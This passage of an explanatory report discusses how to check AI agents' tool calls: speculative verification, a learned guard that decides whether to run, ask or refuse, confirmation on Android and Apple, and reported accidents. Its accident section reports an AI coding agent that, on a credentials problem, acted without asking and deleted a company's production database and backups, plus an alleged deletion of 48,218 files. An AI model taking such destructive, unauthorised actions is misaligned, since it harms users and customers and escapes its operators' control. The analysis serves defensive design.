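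Sherlock therefore verifies only some steps. To find out which matter, Ro and colleagues inserted faults, such as a changed instruction or a wrong output, into more than 100 workflows and measured how much worse the final answer became. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle. Sherlock allocates its verification budget in that order, and among the middle steps it starts with those that combine the most inputs.

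Once a step with a verifier finishes, the next steps start immediately. If the verifier leaves the output essentially unchanged, the pipeline keeps the work done in the meantime. Otherwise it goes back to the failed step, puts in the corrected output and runs the later steps again. The average waste is:

```
expected waste = (1 − m) × cost of the steps run ahead
```

Here *m* is the probability that the verifier leaves the original output unchanged. If three one-second steps have run ahead, the expected waste is 0.6 seconds when *m* is 0.8 and 2.7 seconds when it is 0.1. Verifiers commonly left 60% to 80% of outputs unchanged in instruction, code and mathematics tasks. On tool tasks, some left only 10% to 13% unchanged, so most of the work done by running ahead would be wasted.

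Running ahead instead of waiting for each verifier cut the average time to a fully verified result by 48.7% on a coding benchmark, 30.6% on mathematics and 21.9% on instruction-following tasks. Skipping the checks would be faster still, but Ro and colleagues report that verification raised accuracy by an average of 18.3%.

Sherlock would need two changes for a pipeline that sends emails or makes payments. It places verifiers where errors damage the final answer, but a wrong email in the middle of a chain does harm even if the final answer is correct. It also decides whether a correction matters by measuring how much the wording overlaps. A call that moves a meeting to 9 October overlaps almost completely with one that moves it to 16 October, so a check of tool calls should compare the arguments exactly.

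Sherlock's rollback only discards text and computed results. If a call has changed something outside the pipeline, undoing the change requires a second call. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) lists compensatable operations alongside read-only, reversible and irreversible ones. A payment may be compensatable, since a refund returns the money, though perhaps not the fee.

A rollback cannot recover a payment that a thief has already withdrawn, retrieve private data from another company's server, or make somebody forget an email. A reversible call can also have irreversible side effects. If the calendar automatically notifies everyone invited when a meeting is moved, an invitee might cancel her train ticket before the meeting is moved back.

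Wang names two systems, Atomix and Cordon, that are modeled on database transactions. They hold an agent's changes in a staging area, then either commit them or compensate for them. Staging delays a call's effect, so even an irreversible call, such as sending an email, can be cancelled before the commit but not after.

Wang's own experiments concern the information the pipeline gives the model about a call's effects. The experiments changed only the tool's interface and kept the task, the model and the injected fault the same. When the interface handled effects explicitly, for example by making a repeated call harmless or rejecting a change to outdated data, duplicate effects fell by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50. When the interface verified the result, false reports of success or failure fell by 27.8 points. These figures are averages over three families of models, and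 the benefit of verification varied widely between families.

Holding irreversible calls in a queue, as in the earlier 30-second example, also gives a guard time to check them. A guard that takes 0.6 seconds can finish long before the email is sent. The pipeline can run a reversible call and the guard at the same time, then undo the call if the guard rejects it. It has to wait for the guard before running an irreversible call, because that call can't be undone. For the same reason, Song and colleagues never run an irreversible draft early.

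### When to ask a person

Safety Sentry lets a call run, asks the user, or refuses. It refuses only calls that would be unacceptable whatever the user intended. Asking is useful when a call may be exactly what the user wants but the request is ambiguous. For example, if a user asks to email Dana and could mean either of two people, refusing to send any email would be as wrong as picking one at random. A guard that can only classify calls as "safe" or "unsafe" has no good option in such cases.

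The guard computes a probability for each answer. If refusing is the most probable, the pipeline refuses. Otherwise, it compares the other two:

```
q = p(execute) / ( p(execute) + p(ask) )
run the call if q is at least the threshold, otherwise ask
```

If the probabilities are 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, *q* is 0.625. In the tests, the threshold that produced the fewest errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. A call with this *q* would lead to a question in the password manager but run immediately in the ticket system. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the guard, and calls that the guard refuses stay refused at any threshold.

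Chen and colleagues trained the guard on steps from an agent that worked with real office software, such as a team chat and a patient records system filled with invented data. They tested it on 1,436 other steps. The baselines received instructions but no training on this task.

| Guard | Unsafe steps refused | Asked when it should have run the call | Ran the call when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
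| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry (4B) | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email service | 93.5% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

Part of the lead over Claude comes from learning the definitions that Chen and colleagues used. Deciding when to run and when to ask is partly a matter of taste. Two language models made the initial decisions, and the researchers settled disagreements and reviewed the test set. On the unfamiliar service, Claude's overall accuracy was only 4.5 points lower.

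Some of the test steps came with a note on the user's preferences, such as that routine edits need no confirmation. Chen and colleagues picked out pairs of steps that were identical except for a note that changed the correct answer. Safety Sentry was right on 88.4% of the steps without the note and 87.0% of those with it. Claude fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, so it often followed usual practice instead of the user's preference.

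Asking for approval less often matters because people stop reading frequent prompts. Chen and colleagues cite older human-factors research that found frequent warnings lead people to trust the machine and approve alerts without scrutiny. A person who has approved fifty harmless calendar changes is likely to approve the fifty-first without checking the date. The check still takes time but no longer catches much. Chen and colleagues tested the guard by comparing its decisions with labels, so they did not measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

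Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 950 should run, 40 need a question to the user and 10 should be refused. A pipeline that asks about every call would produce 1,000 prompts, which would take 83 minutes to answer at five seconds each. With Safety Sentry's error rates, it would produce about 48 needless prompts and at most 38 useful ones, which would take about seven minutes. Two calls that needed a question would run without one. On the unfamiliar service, the needless prompts would rise to about 157, or four out of five prompts.

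Even with a perfect guard, the confirmation prompt has to give the user enough information to decide. A user can easily approve "Send email to Dana?" without checking which Dana is meant, so it is safer to ask "Send to Dana Reyes (Finance) or Dana Reed (Legal)?" Safety Sentry writes such a question itself, which is partly why it takes ten times as long as Llama Guard. In an unsupervised pipeline, nobody may be there to answer, so the developer also has to decide what happens after a timeout. For an irreversible call, the safe default is not to execute it and to record it as a missing call.

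### Which check for which call

Rules, guards, delays and prompts work best together because each covers a different gap. Under the condition given earlier, a fast agent mainly changes whether low-stakes calls are worth checking.

| Kind of call | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the user's own data | Schema check and a fixed list of tools | A wrong result costs little, and a guard could take longer than the call |
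| Lookup on an outside server | Rule that limits the addresses | The request itself can leak data |
| Reversible change, such as moving a meeting | Run at once with a guard in parallel, and undo if necessary | The user does not wait, provided that nobody receives a notification |
| Message to another person | Rule on recipients, then a short delay while a guard reads the message | A rule can't judge the text, and the delay hides the guard's time |
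| Large payment or permanent deletion | Rule on amount and target, then human approval | A guard's remaining errors cost too much |

Except for Sherlock's, these results come from agents built on large models or models of unstated size. StepGuard's agent has 35 billion parameters, though it uses only about 3 billion per token, and Safety Sentry reviewed steps written by GPT-5.5 and Claude. CapLite is the main exception among the defences tested against attacks.

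A guard may perform differently on a small model's calls because small models make different mistakes. They often write the wrong date or invent an identifier without an attacker's involvement, and such a call can look harmless. Zheng and colleagues drew StepGuard's training data from records of which 63% involved instructions hidden in tool results or other outside content, and fewer than 8% had incorrect arguments as the main failure. StepGuard's 99% detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it would notice an incorrect argument, such as the wrong Friday for a rescheduled meeting.

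## Reports from deployed systems and accidents

Google and Apple both let app developers use a small on-device model that calls functions in the app. For each function, someone has to decide whether the user must approve a call before it runs. Press reports describe two accidents in 2026 involving Claude, a large model, but several of the causes were unrelated to the model's size.

### Gemini Nano on Android

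Gemini Nano is Google's language model for phones and laptops. It runs entirely on the device, so it works offline. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, app developers can either manage the conversation and tools directly or use a component called `AgentRunner`, which keeps the history and runs the loop of tool calls and results.

The tools can come from AppFunctions, an Android interface through which an app describes its functions to a model. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares these functions to the tools of the Model Context Protocol. An app's own agent can call only that app's functions. Calling functions in other apps requires a permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. A faulty agent in a calendar app could therefore ruin the calendar, but it couldn't use AppFunctions to make a payment in a banking app.

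*An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes adding an on-device agent to an app that finds shared bikes. The agent can use three of the app's functions as tools, all of them lookups, and is limited to eight turns. Its instructions are to look up a network's identifier before searching for stations, and never to guess coordinates. The app shows the user a small label for each call. The published code has no step for the user to approve calls, but lookups hardly need one.

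A developer who copied this setup for a calendar app would need to be more careful. The agent discovers its tools automatically, so a deletion function the developer added for Google's assistant could also become available to the app's own agent.

Google's *Add the AppFunctions API to your app* advises developers to expose only "safe, non-destructive" tasks and to test inputs that a model might write, such as "dollars" instead of "USD". It also warns that if a call leaves out an optional number, the function receives 0, even if the developer set the default to 10. A clean-up function with an optional argument for how many recent entries to keep would therefore delete all of them if the model left out that argument, even though the call followed the schema.

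Some of Google's own examples are not harmless. The overview lists "Send message" as a possible function. Google's *AEP guideline*, which sets the conditions for an early access programme, includes food orders, support for purchases and locking doors among its use cases. The guideline's requirements don't mention a confirmation step, although the mandatory integration tests could include one.

The terms of the ML Kit interface make developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their app's own agent. Google does restrict the model to running while the app is in the foreground, so somebody probably has the app open when a call runs. It also gives each app a usage quota, which would eventually stop a runaway loop.

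Google sets stricter rules for its own Gemini assistant, which can operate other apps. According to Google's post *Android's Agentic Future*, the assistant starts a task only when the user tells it to, works only in apps the user has allowed, and is "designed to require user confirmation" before a purchase. The post includes no such commitment for messages or deletions. Users can watch the assistant work, and a notification they can't dismiss stays on the screen until the assistant stops.

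### Apple's on-device model and Siri

Apple's *Expanding generation with tool calling* describes nearly the same loop. The framework runs the developer's code whenever the model calls a tool. It also ensures that the arguments match their declared types, but a valid call can still be wrong.

According to Apple's *Tool*, a tool may "perform side effects", but unlike a tool in the Model Context Protocol, it has no field that marks it as destructive. Neither page describes a confirmation step, so a developer who wants one has to add it to the app.

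The framework lets developers require the model to call a tool before it answers. They then have to set an exit condition, because otherwise the model keeps calling the tool. Repeating a recipe search wastes time, but repeating a write call such as `send_email` could send Dana one message after another.

The other feature lets the framework roll the conversation back to an earlier state when a tool fails, but this doesn't undo anything outside the conversation. If the model has sent an email and the next tool fails, the rollback may remove the record of the email from the conversation, and a retry could then send it again. Developers can choose to keep the conversation intact instead.

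Siri reaches apps through a separate interface, App Intents, which does include a confirmation method. Apple tells developers to call *requestConfirmation()* before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". The method asks the person to confirm and returns only if they do. If they cancel, it throws an error, which normally keeps the rest of the code from running. The model can't skip this check, because the check is part of the app's code and not an instruction in the model's prompt.

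Siri may also ask the user to confirm an action when the app hasn't requested it. An Apple engineer explains in *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, such as deletions, if the app uses App Schemas, Apple's standard descriptions of common actions. Here "confirm" means asking the user, not approving the action. Because "may" leaves Apple to decide when Siri asks, a developer with an irreversible action should still call the confirmation method.

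Apple's *App Intents updates* lists two relevant additions from June 2026. Apps can identify shared or public items so that the system asks the user before a destructive or sensitive action on them. Developers can also add undo support to an action. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an action can declare a risk level that the system respects. An Apple engineer referred the question to another forum without answering it.

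| Who makes the call | Who decides whether to ask the user | Confirmation in the official documents |
|---|---|---|
| An app's own agent on Gemini Nano | The app's developer | None named |
| Google's Gemini assistant | Google | Before purchases |
| An app's own agent on Apple's model | The app's developer | None named |
| Siri, in an app with App Schemas | Apple, and the developer can add a prompt | Siri may ask before side effects such as deletions |
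| Siri, in an app without them | The app's developer | Recommended before destructive or unsafe work |

The two rows about an app's own agent most resemble the pipelines in the earlier tests, and in both rows confirmation depends entirely on the developer.

### The PocketOS accident of 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was stored with Railway, a cloud provider. This timeline combines Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* with a report by Techzine:

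| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | PocketOS has an access token for Railway that is meant for a limited purpose but carries broad rights. Its backups are on the same storage volume as the database. |
| 24 April | The agent is working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. It runs into a problem with credentials and tries to fix it without asking. |
| Within nine seconds, by Crane's account | The agent uses the token to send one call to Railway. The call deletes the volume, including the production database and the backups. |
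| The following hours | Rental companies are missing recent bookings and can't find records for some people who arrive to collect cars. Somebody has to reconstruct the data by hand. |
| Afterwards | The agent writes that it had acted on unchecked assumptions. Crane describes the accident on X and contacts lawyers. |

This is essentially one side's account. Live Science cites Crane as the source for the deletion and for the claim that it took nine seconds. Techzine cites him for what the agent was doing, but presents the token's broad permissions and the lack of confirmation as facts. Railway may describe these differently, and Crane, as a customer who has called in lawyers, has a reason to emphasize Railway's role.

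The reports are also not fully consistent about what survived. Both describe the backups as deleted, but Techzine adds that the most recent restore point was months old, so an older copy must have existed. It reported that data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered". That was an early report, and PocketOS may have recovered more since. The safest description is that the company lost access to months of data and could restore only part of it at the time.

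The agent's confession, which Live Science used for its headline, is weak evidence about the cause. It may not match what happened, just as a model can report sending an email that it never sent, and the user's accusation may have influenced it. A log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence.

### What a small model would have changed

A restricted token would probably have prevented the accident, because Railway would have rejected the call. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it. If Railway had required a second call with the same token, the agent could have sent that too. The request for approval has to go somewhere the agent can't access, such as an employee's phone.

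With separate backups, PocketOS could have restored the database after the deletion. If Railway had kept the deleted volume for a day before erasing it, somebody could have reversed the call. A stop button would have helped little, because a single call did all the damage.

None of this depends on the size of the model. A provider that receives a valid token and a valid command has no reason to treat the call differently because a 4-billion-parameter model wrote it.

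A small model might have come to make the call differently. The agent had to find a token in one place, work out that it would be accepted in another, and write a working command for Railway. A small model might have failed at one of these steps, just as weak models often failed to carry out an attacker's instructions in the attack tests. But small models can also respond to an obstacle with a destructive call. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, Llama-xLAM-2-8B often used a destructive function when the one it needed was missing. Even without an obstacle, a small model could delete the wrong volume by copying the wrong identifier.

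The agent's access matters more than either of these differences. A coding agent can usually run any command its user could. The BikeShare agent has three lookups, and even a far more capable model couldn't use them to delete a database. If a developer gave the small model a general command line, that protection would disappear.

Techzine similarly concludes that safety rules in prompts and configurations are not enforceable controls. Lan and colleagues' leak tests support this, since a network rule worked where a prompt warning often failed.

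### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The evidence for the second accident is much weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, describes a Reddit post by a developer who had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the post, the agent deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post.

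The claim that Claude Code deleted the files comes from one person and remains unconfirmed. The article's headline includes the word "allegedly", but its text presents the deletion as a fact. The exact figures suggest that the developer had a log, or at least counted the files, but they don't prove it. The post's removal doesn't show that the story was false, since people delete posts for many reasons.

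If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files per second. A person who noticed after 30 seconds and stopped it at once would have lost about 14,000 files. The speed is weak evidence about the model, because one short command can delete a whole folder. A small model could write the same command, and the computer would run it just as fast.

### What a collection of cases can tell

The security company Cyera has published a larger collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, whose summary mentions 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The summary calls the cases "alarming" but doesn't explain how Cyera selected them. Cyera sells products for monitoring and controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The cases may still be real, but the number can't be used as an estimate until somebody has checked them.

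Such a check would start with the original reports, because several articles can describe one accident, as with PocketOS, and it could be counted more than once. A reader would also need to know which model was involved in each case, what it had access to, and whether anyone other than the affected user had confirmed the damage. The collection would be more useful for studying small models if it recorded each model's size and separated wrong calls from faults in the surrounding software.

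Even a carefully checked collection would show only that these failures can happen. To get a rate, one would have to divide the number of harmful calls by the number of all calls, and news reports provide neither figure. The number of published reports depends on three things:

```
expected reports = write calls × share that do harm × share of harmful calls made public
```

Two hypothetical apps show how little the number of reports reveals:

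| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Write calls | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that do harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful calls | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of harmful calls made public | 1 in 1,000 | All |
| Expected reports | 1 | 1 |

Each app can expect one report, although a call in app A is a hundred times as likely to do harm.

By the same arithmetic, an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. If each of app A's 1,000 harmful calls independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none does. Suppose a reader initially thinks an app is equally likely to be as harmful as A or completely harmless. After hearing of no accidents, the reader should still assign a 27% probability to the app being as harmful as A. If only 1 in 10,000 harmful calls became public, that probability would be 48%, barely below the initial 50%.

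Probably only a small share of the tool-call errors made by small models on phones becomes public. A meeting scheduled for the wrong Friday affects two people, who may blame each other or the calendar app instead of the model, so it is less likely to be reported than a deleted company database that affects many customers. Because the model runs on the device, the company that made it may also never receive a record of the function call.

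There may also have been few chances for serious accidents so far. O'Reilly used an early test version of Google's agent library in November 2026. Only registered testers can use an app's connection to Gemini until the developer publishes it. If developers follow Google's advice, most of the first functions will be harmless. A lack of accidents under these conditions wouldn't show what happens once millions of people use small models to send messages and make payments.

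A developer can get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the app's own write calls. If none of 3,000 sampled calls is harmful, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the reviewer can recognise a harmful call. The reviewer usually needs to see the user's request as well as the call, since only the request shows, for example, which Friday the user meant. Apple's framework keeps a transcript of the session with its tool calls, and the ML Kit agent library sends the app an event for each call, so developers on both platforms can collect such a sample if their users agree to share it.
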